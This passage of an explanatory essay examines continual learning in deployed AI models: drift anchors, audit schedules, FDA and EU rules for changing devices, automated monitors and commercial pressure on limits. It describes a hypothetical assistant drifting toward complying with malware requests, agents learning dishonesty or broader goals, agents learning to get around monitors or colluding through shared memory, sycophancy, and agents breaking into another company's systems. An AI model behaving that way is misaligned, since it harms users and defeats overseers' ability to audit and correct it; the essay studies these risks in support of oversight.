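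CodeBot shows the difference, again with a moving anchor, a constant reward for complying and 1% compliance at the start. Its compliance passes 1.5% at the fifth update. If auditors check each update before release and allow no more than 1.5%, they stop CodeBot ten weeks after it began learning, and no customer ever uses a version above the limit. If CodeBot instead updates every five hours and the audits run behind it, customers get the fifth version on the second day and the auditors reject it two weeks later. By then CodeBot is on its 72nd version and complies 93% of the time.

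Limiting the number of updates does little unless somebody also audits them. A company that combined two weeks of learning into one large update, with a correspondingly weaker KL penalty, could take CodeBot from 1% to 89% in one release, a jump that an audit would easily find.

A company that doesn't want to wait for review can use the last audited checkpoint as a fixed anchor and limit how far new versions move from it. If every new version stays within 0.1 nats of that checkpoint over a whole reply, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the checkpoint has a probability below 1.2% in any new version, whether 67 or 134 versions are awaiting review. This is a much weaker assurance than an audit.

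The model would also use up this allowance long before the verdict. With updates of 0.01 nats, the allowance would run out in fifteen hours if every update pushed the model in the same direction, and in about two days if the changes were random. To make it last for all 67 updates, the company would have to limit each one to about 0.0015 nats if the changes are random, or about 0.00002 nats if they all push the same way. Even if a snapshot passes review, it and the live model may have moved in opposite directions from the old anchor. They can then be 0.4 nats apart, and the company has to pull the live model back before it can use the snapshot as the new anchor.

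Another option is to do the review once, in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed certified regions of weights partly because revalidating a model after every update is often impractical. Any number of updates inside a certified region would need no further review of the certified property. But the method isn't yet practical for large models, and auditors would still have to check every property that the certificate doesn't cover.

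### Three routes to a different goal

Before an ordinary release, companies usually do safety training near the end of training, so later training has little chance to undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage, and a model that learns from live use loses it. The post suggests restoring it with a small amount of character training (which reinforces the model's intended personality and values) before each new version goes live.

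An audit may also cover less of the system than it used to. An agent that has worked for months has a memory full of its own experiences. A company could invent such a memory for testing, but according to the post, it probably wouldn't contain the same chains of cause and effect as months of real work.

The post identifies three routes by which a learning agent's goals could change. In the first, tasks done after release reward behaviour that nobody chose to reinforce. A company can remove training tasks that encourage dishonesty before release, but afterwards customers decide the tasks. The post compares this to human jobs, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. In a 2026 experiment by Wang and others, separate from OpenAI's work on personas, an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework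 while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Jobs that last for weeks may also favour agents that plan for long-term results.

If the rewards stay the same and the anchor keeps moving, updating less often only delays the result. CodeBot reaches 60% compliance after fifty updates, which takes ten days at one update every five hours and nearly two years at one every two weeks. Two years gives engineers time to notice the trend and correct the reward, which would change the result. A fixed anchor holds compliance at 1.1% on any schedule.

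Values can also change through reflection. Richard Ngo, whom the post quotes, describes value systematisation as an agent coming to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. The results could be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone.

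An agent might reflect like this because its goals of being helpful, honest and harmless conflict, or because its developers want it to, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. It might also meet a situation in which nobody has clear preferences, or change its mind about a basic fact. An agent that values conscious welfare might come to doubt that consciousness exists. The post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree that reflection would trigger systematisation. The argument rests mostly on analogy with people, and an agent might reason well about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worthwhile.

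Slowing weight updates seems to help least when an agent's values change through its own reflection. The agent reflects while it works, so how much it reflects depends on how many tasks it does. Weight updates only make its conclusions last, and if it can save them as notes, a cap on weight updates may not delay the change at all. The values it ends up with probably depend on its starting values and the arguments it finds, so slower updates would mostly affect when it reaches them.

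Auditors could still change the outcome if they can read the agent's reasoning and see where it is heading. Behavioural tests are less likely to help, because a utilitarian and a person with ordinary moral intuitions agree about most everyday choices. An agent could therefore reorganise its values and still pass every test that uses everyday cases.

Values may also spread from one running copy of a model to another. The post expects companies to let copies share memories or weight updates, because it would be wasteful for each copy to learn everything separately. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post summarises, thinks values that aim at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, since an agent that has them has a reason to pass them on. Some chatbots have already adopted personas that encourage users to call up the same persona in other chats and to post instructions for doing so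 online. Those personas needed people to spread them between chats, but a shared update would not.

Slowing updates can stop a trait from spreading by this route if reviewers use the extra time. Suppose a trait appears in one conversation in a million, and each update doubles its odds because conversations with the trait supply more than their share of the training data. After twenty updates it appears in about half of all conversations. That takes four days on the five-hour cycle and forty weeks on the two-week cycle. If reviewers use the longer interval to remove 60% of the affected conversations from each batch, each update multiplies the odds by 0.8 and the trait dies out. But a trait can also spread between updates through a shared memory, and a cap on updates wouldn't slow that.

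According to the post, the routes can reinforce each other. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its tasks, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and pass the goal on. A reader suggested adding wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. The writers agreed they should have mentioned it, although they consider it less central. Once an agent could set its own reward, slower updates would only postpone the consequences.

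### Proposals for governing a changing model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several ways to regulate a model that changes after its evaluation, but says none of them is fully developed.

A drift bound triggers a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its evaluated version. A regulator would have to specify the measure, the prompts and the checkpoint, and decide whether the model may keep learning during the new evaluation. If learning continues, another 67 updates could go live before the evaluation ends. If learning has to pause, the bound works as a rate limit. With updates of 0.01 nats, a trigger at 0.1 nats would be reached every fifteen hours to two days, so a company that can complete only one audit every two weeks would spend most of its time waiting.

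The Oxford group would also require detailed logs of what the model learned, to help investigators decide whether a harmful act came from the original training or from later learning. Keeping useful logs would be hard, because a service like Cursor's collects far more text in each cycle than anyone can read. A log of the data also doesn't show what the model learned from it, as with the harmless-looking notes of Zhao's agents.

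Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once, and evaluators would state how long they expect their results to remain valid. This suits a model that keeps learning better than a one-time test does, but regulators would need permanent access to the company's training data, weights and update process, as well as staff who could act quickly. They would also need the power to stop an update, because without it they might see the model drift and be unable to intervene.

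Companies might adopt a simpler arrangement on their own, as the LessWrong post expects. They would keep the learning agent mostly in-house, give a few trusted partners access, and release vetted snapshots to the public. The post presents this prediction as uncertain. The prediction also depends on competition from open models not pushing companies into releasing the learning agent itself. Even then, the arrangement would leave risk inside the company, where the agent would keep learning between snapshots, perhaps while doing important research. An audit of a snapshot wouldn't show how the agent had changed since.

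### Medical devices that change after approval

Regulators of medical devices have already written rules for software that changes after approval. In the United States, makers generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's current guidance on writing these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition.

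Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a plan has three parts. It lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the conditions for a rollback. And it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A plan can cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but adding a new kind of prediction needs a new application. A maker that departs from its authorised plan may be selling an adulterated or misbranded device, which is illegal.

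The FDA explicitly allows for automatic updates. The 2024 edition of its guidance covers "continuous learning" and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go and state how often they expect to update, which could be once a year or continuously. It also recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version, which is close to using a fixed anchor and a moving one together. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record the failure and not release the change.

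Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, is an example of this. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (how reliably it detects the disease and rules it out) that the FDA had accepted for the original. The maker also checked that the update did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. The fixed targets guard against biocreep, the gradual decline that could build up if each update were compared only with the version before it.

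The FDA also limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker has to compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

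Few makers have used the plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them in 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The share may be rising. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found a plan mentioned in the records of 12 of the 86 devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026.

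Devices that learn continuously are rarer still. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency hadn't yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that devices on the market are still generally locked after authorisation. The American experience therefore shows that regulators can approve a series of planned changes in advance, but it offers little evidence on whether they could supervise a model that learns every few hours.

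A plan also works best for a device with a narrow purpose and a clear right answer. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. CodeBot's maker could list "better code for this year's new libraries" as a planned change, but it couldn't list everything that an assistant might learn from its users' approval. The maker could still use one part of the FDA's approach and check that an update hasn't worsened anything it wasn't meant to change. Those checks would have to cover refusals, honesty and any other trait that matters, and that list would still be hard to write.

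The FDA is still working out its approach to devices that use generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. Its discussion paper on these devices covers monitoring after release, foundation models and AI agents, and the agency invited comments until 19 October 2026 (FDA, 2026).

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act treats changes to high-risk systems similarly. A maker has to put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new assessment, unless the maker defined the change in advance and documented it during the first assessment.

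It isn't clear how far the exception goes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a maker must give about its planned changes. A description such as "the model will improve from user feedback" might cover almost anything, while a list of exact changes would exclude most continual learning. Afdideh and colleagues also say that no European law yet has an equivalent to the American plans, even though the Act allows for predetermined changes.

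Medical devices in Europe must also satisfy a separate regulation, under which an update to a learning device may count as a significant change and require another assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that the paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell static models. The reform would introduce change control plans, but only for changes that the maker could foresee when it applied, which excludes much of what an innovative device might learn later.

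Article 15 of the AI Act also addresses feedback loops. It requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. CodeBot has a similar problem with users who learn to push back. But the rule sets no measurable limit, and a coding assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Accident reports can't make up for unclear rules about updates. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study by Babic and others of 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's database of adverse events. A gradual decline in a model's performance doesn't count as an adverse event, so makers don't have to report it. A similar database for chatbots would record the occasional disaster but could miss a refusal rate that fell a little every week.

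### Automated review

Automation is the most obvious way to fit a review into five hours. Afdideh and colleagues built an automated gate for medical models that follows fixed rules. After each round of retraining, it compares the new version with a fixed reference, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. A separate alarm goes off when the version already in use is at risk. In the worst case, the gate rejects an update while the current model is failing, and the company has nothing safe to serve unless it can return to an older version.

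In a test on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the original model detected 72.3% of cases. A later version detected 70.2%, which was above the minimum but far enough below the reference for the gate to send it to clinicians. The gate approved the next version, which detected 69.7%, so a fixed reference didn't by itself make the decisions consistent. The researchers had designed several of the updates to trigger particular decisions, and they describe the thresholds as illustrative. The alarm also measures drift only in the incoming patient data, so it can't detect a change in how those data relate to the illness. Afdideh's group leaves that problem for future work.

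Fixed rules can check only what somebody has thought to measure, but a language model can read thousands of an agent's answers and judge whether any seem manipulative, which is closer to what human auditors do. The Oxford group says that checking every batch of updates will require "machines checking machines". The LessWrong post suggests going further and reviewing individual examples, so that an agent would learn from a conversation only after a monitoring model had approved the agent's output.

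Whether review can keep pace depends largely on which model does the monitoring. A weaker model with frozen weights is easier to trust, but it may be unable to follow some of what the agent learns. The agent's reasoning may also become harder for it to read, as in Sullivan and Koller's experiment. A monitor as capable as the agent can keep up, but it may have the same flaws. If the two share a memory, they could also use it to coordinate. Without access to that memory, though, the monitor would know less than the agent it checks.

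One reader of the post proposed that the monitor learn alongside the agent, so that the agent has less chance to exploit fixed weaknesses in the monitor. The company would then have a second model whose standards could drift. If both models drifted slightly towards leniency each week, the agent could pass every review while moving far from the checkpoint that people had vetted. Someone would have to compare the monitor with its own fixed anchor, for example by regularly testing it on old cases that people had already decided.

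The agent must also never learn from the monitor's scores because, according to the post, training would then teach it to get around the monitor. Withholding the scores isn't enough if the company trains only on examples that passed, because the agent still learns which kinds of output get through. Engineers could reduce this leak by using one monitor to filter the training data and another, whose results never reach training, to decide on releases.

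A company that replaces human reviewers with models mainly loses independence. If a human auditor misses a flaw half the time by chance, the flaw has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten separate audits. But a monitoring model that misses a flaw because it shares the agent's blind spot will miss it every time, no matter how many reviews it does. The testers who felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o also noticed something that wasn't on their list. A model reviewer might do the same, but companies would need evidence that it does before letting it replace people.

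People can still check a model that reviews updates. Suppose it reviews all 1,750 updates in a year, and human auditors fully re-examine 26 of the approved ones, chosen at random. If the model wrongly approves 10% of updates, the auditors have a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it wrongly approves 1%, or about 17 updates a year, they have only a 23% chance. To raise that to 95%, they would have to re-examine about 300 updates a year, more than eleven times as many as one team could manage if each took two weeks.

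## What tight limits cost, and the pressure to loosen them

A company that audits every update for two weeks delays useful lessons along with harmful ones. Researchers call this a trade-off between stability, a model's ability to keep doing what it already does well, and plasticity, its ability to learn something new. Anchoring protects stability but reduces plasticity somewhat.

Elastic weight consolidation can make new tasks harder to learn as the model learns more of them, because the original method adds a separate penalty for every earlier task. Suppose the new task and each earlier task pull on a weight like springs of equal strength, the new task towards a new value and the earlier tasks towards the old one. The weight settles halfway to the new value if there is one earlier task, but only a tenth of the way if there are nine.

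A KL budget limits gains in skill by the same arithmetic that limits harm. Suppose the vetted CodeBot uses a newly released library correctly in 10% of its replies. With a budget of 0.1 nats for the whole reply, an update could raise that to at most about 26%. Reaching 90% would take about 1.76 nats, and the same budget on malware requests would let the chance of a harmful reply rise from one in a million to about 16%. Engineers can set a loose budget for library questions and a tight one for malware, but only if they can sort the prompts in advance.

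### What stability has cost in experiments

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (April 2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether learning agents could keep both their old skills and their safety rules. Two of the tests used simulated running robots that lost legs, got them back and had to stay under a speed limit. In the third, a robot arm learned to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then went through the three tasks again. The arm was supposed to avoid tipping a coffee mug that stood in its way.

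The researchers trained each method with five random seeds. Ordinary PPO does nothing to preserve old skills or limit safety violations. PPO with elastic weight consolidation anchors the weights to preserve old skills but ignores safety. CPO limits safety violations but does nothing to preserve old skills. The researchers' own method, Safe EWC, anchors the weights and also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

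| Method | Two-legged robot: reward | Two-legged robot: speeding violations | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: mug-tipping cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,000 |
| PPO with anchored weights | 2,037 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,000 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 69,000 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,000 |

Anchoring alone had almost no downside here, but it didn't reliably improve safety. Violations were 13% lower on the two-legged robot and 20% higher on a four-legged one, and both differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

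The safety penalty, not the anchor, caused the fall from 88% to 14% on the arm's tasks, because the penalty is the only difference between Safe EWC and the second method. Some of the gain in safety may come from inactivity, since an arm that seldom reaches for the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug. On the running robots, Safe EWC earned about a fifth less reward than PPO, but the reward was for speed, so any robot that obeyed the speed limit would have lost some.

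CPO had no anchor, and its safety violations jumped when the arm moved from the tap task to the button task, although the rule about the mug hadn't changed. They jumped again the second time the arm reached the button task. An update that teaches an unrelated skill can apparently disturb a safety habit even when training still penalises violations.

These were small agents facing sudden changes that the training program knew about, so the figures are a weak guide to how much a chatbot would lose. A closer example is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. One method, a moving anchor, trains each new version partly to match the output probabilities of the version before. It was the only method whose model, after training on tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, scored at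 or above its starting level on all three. But methods of this kind struggled to replace outdated facts in a test based on changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning on correct answers adapted best to the changed facts, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

Earlier experiments found similar drawbacks. In one, a KL penalty kept Kaczér's models from learning altered arithmetic. All of these drawbacks were measured on particular tasks and at particular settings of a limit. The largest drawbacks people attribute to tight limits are predictions about what a less restricted model could do.

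### Founding a new field

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most ambitious case for changing the weights. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he distinguishes information, used to keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about the world. He argues that notes can supply information, but that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert they might become after twenty years in a field.

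Byrnes then imagines a new science, very different from anything in a language model's training data. Somebody puts a giant textbook on it into the model's context window (the text the model can consult while it works) without changing the model's weights. He thinks the model couldn't understand, criticise and build on the subject. If so, a datacentre full of such models, sealed off for the equivalent of a century, wouldn't produce the new sciences and schools of philosophy that a sealed-off population of human geniuses would.

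His full position supports looser limits less than this suggests. In a passage that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes, he says he believes language models can't do open-ended learning, the kind by which people have invented field after field since 30000 BC. His claim that such learning would require continual weight updates applies only if he is wrong about that. On his view, a company that removed its limits would take on the risk without gaining this ability.

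One reader asked why it wouldn't count as learning if a database came to hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes replied that this wasn't what he meant by real continual learning, so part of the dispute is about what the word means. Another reader suggested that if continual learning gave a model new abilities, it shouldn't be too hard to produce frozen snapshots that had most of them. This matters for safety because a company could then let a model learn in-house and audit each snapshot before release. Even if Byrnes is right that the weights must change somewhere, customers don't have to use a model while its weights are changing.

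In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that most jobs need much less than this. A model that works for a company mainly needs that company's facts and preferences. After each task it can write short notes, which stay in its context window, and longer documentation, which it looks up when needed. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, half of it is reserved for the current task, and ten tasks a day add 1,000 tokens of notes each. The notes would fill the other half in 50 days. By then there may be a new model, which can take over the notes and compress them. General ability improves only when a new model replaces the old one, and the developer can test each new model in the usual way.

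Critics of the post replied that some skills don't fit into notes. A model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but not how to play like the best humans. HunterJay answered that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, and a fresh copy could then play better. He proposes training models to write better notes by rewarding them when fresh copies do well with those notes, but hasn't tested the idea. He also says that if the gap between new models shrank from 50 days to an hour, the process would amount to continual learning. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how often the weights should change.

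### Notes and weights on the same tasks

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) compared the two kinds of learning on the same puzzles in *Continual-ARC*. Each puzzle has a hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another. A learner worked through 200 examples of 25 rules, with rules returning on new grids after long gaps. Every wrong answer or request for a demonstration added one penalty point, and failing an example added the full 16. The researchers then froze the learner and tested it on new examples of the same rules and on 100 rules it had never seen. They scored it by the share of penalty points it avoided compared with a copy that had learned nothing.

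After its weights were trained, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unseen ones. When it kept its own notes instead, it saved nothing on familiar rules. A system that stored a working program for each rule saved 65% on familiar rules but only 3% on unseen ones. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, took good notes when it had expert guidance and saved 74% on familiar rules. Its 7% saving on unseen rules may be due to chance.

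This supports the view that weight changes can teach general skills that notes don't capture. But the Qwen model learned by imitating the replies of GLM-5.3 Flash, which had expert guidance that Qwen never saw. Training failed when Lenton and colleagues had Qwen learn from rewards or from its own outputs instead. So the experiment doesn't show that a model can discover new skills on its own, as Byrnes's argument requires, or that learning from users' reactions would produce the same gain.

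The comparison on Qwen3-8B partly supports both sides. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of the gain when the model moved to the next subject. A method that edits a running playbook, which is closer to HunterJay's notes, also improved and then declined at the same point. But on long chains of actions in a web application, both the playbook and ordinary fine-tuning beat the unaided model at every length. This setting resembles the one HunterJay has in mind, where a model keeps doing related tasks.

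Token use also affects whether to store material in weights or as text. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that weight memory was more accurate than text memory. Storing the material in weights took about 57 million more tokens than storing it as text for retrieval, but saved about 310 tokens per question, so weights used fewer tokens overall after roughly 180,000 questions. Text is therefore more efficient for one person's history, while weights are more efficient for something that thousands of customers will ask about.

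None of these experiments settles whether open-ended learning needs new weights. A better test would be to give two copies of a strong model a subject absent from their training data, with no teacher, and let one copy update its weights while the other kept notes. Both would then face problems that require building on the subject rather than recalling it. If the copy with notes did as well as the other, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's argument. If neither improved, that would support his stronger claim and weaken the case for looser limits.

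The experiments so far compare updating weights with keeping notes, not tight limits on weight updates with loose ones. Even if updating weights worked better, that wouldn't show that limits reduce the model's skill. To test that, researchers would have to run the same learner with several limits on its divergence from one fixed anchor, then plot its skill against the divergence allowed.

### The case against freezing a deployed agent

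*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a position paper for ICML 2026, argues that many deployed agents should never stop learning. The claim is limited to agents that still receive a reward signal after release and work in a world too complex to master in training. The agent's actions change that world, conditions shift, people revise what they want, and situations arise that the training never included. In the paper's simulated example, a pendulum's joint gradually rusts. A frozen controller fails as the friction builds up, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

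Their strongest commercial example, besides Cursor's autocomplete, is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. In 2021 it deployed a system that learned from live results which driver to send to each passenger. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Before deploying the system, Lyft ran extensive tests, switching back and forth between policies to compare them.

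The paper responds to safety concerns by arguing that a frozen policy isn't safe either, because it degrades or needs people to step in. This is convincing for a rusting joint but less so for a chatbot's refusal to write malware, which doesn't wear out in the same way, although users do find new ways around it. The argument also depends on the reward being trustworthy. Composer's needless questions and GPT-4o's flattery both came from rewards that looked reasonable to the companies using them. Lyft's system could only match drivers with riders, which left much less room for a bad reward to teach it something dangerous.

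Behdin and her co-authors accept that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, but they object to people deciding when it happens. They want the agent to decide when and how to update. They also recommend treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which would make rollback and auditing harder, though they advise keeping a fallback policy ready.

Their evidence shows that learning after release can beat not learning, but it doesn't show how much a service loses by waiting for an audit before it deploys each update. Suppose a frozen coding model's acceptance rate falls by one percentage point a month. If a company audits snapshots one after another for two weeks each, the version its customers use is between two and four weeks old. On average, its acceptance rate would be about 0.7 points lower than that of a model that updated continuously, which many companies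 could accept. If the rate fell by ten points a month, the loss would be about seven points, and companies would be strongly tempted to skip the audit. A company could measure its own loss by deliberately serving older checkpoints to some of its customers.

### Competition and the cheapest way to learn

The commercial argument for loosening limits depends on whether models that learn without them are more capable. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that bounded updates will be enough for most work but suggests that the hardest problems, such as cancer research, might require unbounded ones. It also predicts that developers will release open models that learn without limits once continual learning is common. If those models are clearly better, companies that sell restricted models will have a reason to remove the restrictions.

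Parts of this are plausible, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it without an anchor, and Trajectory already sells automatic retraining of open models. But the pressure would come from a gap in ability between bounded and unbounded learners, and nobody has measured that gap. Prominent people disagree about how large the benefits of continual learning would be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January 2026, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regard its absence as a major obstacle to general AI. The researcher Nathan Lambert expected that scaling up existing systems alone would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

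If companies kept their freely learning models in-house, as the LessWrong post expects, they would get the research benefits and have less reason to loosen the limits on the models they sell. But regulators might object to a large gap between the internal models and the public ones.

Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) suggests that a company might pay for its own model checkpoint, continually trained on its code, documents and internal messages. Knoche notes that firms already pay more than $200,000 a year for a senior engineer, so even an expensive service could be worthwhile.

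Cost, however, discourages providers from giving each customer different weights, because they save money by processing many customers' requests together on the same weights. HunterJay adds that a customised model has to be retrained whenever a better base model appears. Knoche therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a company computes once and shares among many users.

Pooling also helps the model learn. In Continual-ARC, the trained model generalised better when it learned from two or four users at once, because their tasks gave it more varied data. Cost and performance therefore both favour one shared model, even though it could spread a harmful lesson to every user.

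Looser limits can make a model safer by letting developers correct it faster. If CodeBot starts giving dangerous advice in a situation its developers didn't foresee, retraining it that day may fix the cause better than a new instruction would. A tight anchor slows that repair. But looser limits also make it easier for learning to overwrite the safety training, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns.

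### How developers have treated other voluntary limits

There is no public record of a developer keeping or abandoning a limit on how far a deployed model may drift, so the nearest evidence is how developers have treated their other voluntary commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had promised to slow down whatever its rivals did, then made that promise depend on them, as the commercial argument would lead us to expect.

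But that summer, two competing companies accepted delays to valuable work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

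Those pauses followed serious incidents, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. Gradual drift may never cause an incident that forces a pause. If CodeBot refused slightly fewer malware requests each week, no single week's change would seem like a reason to pause, while the cost of pausing would be obvious to the sales team. A drift limit would probably be easier to keep if the company had decided in advance what would trigger a pause and someone outside the company could check whether it had happened.
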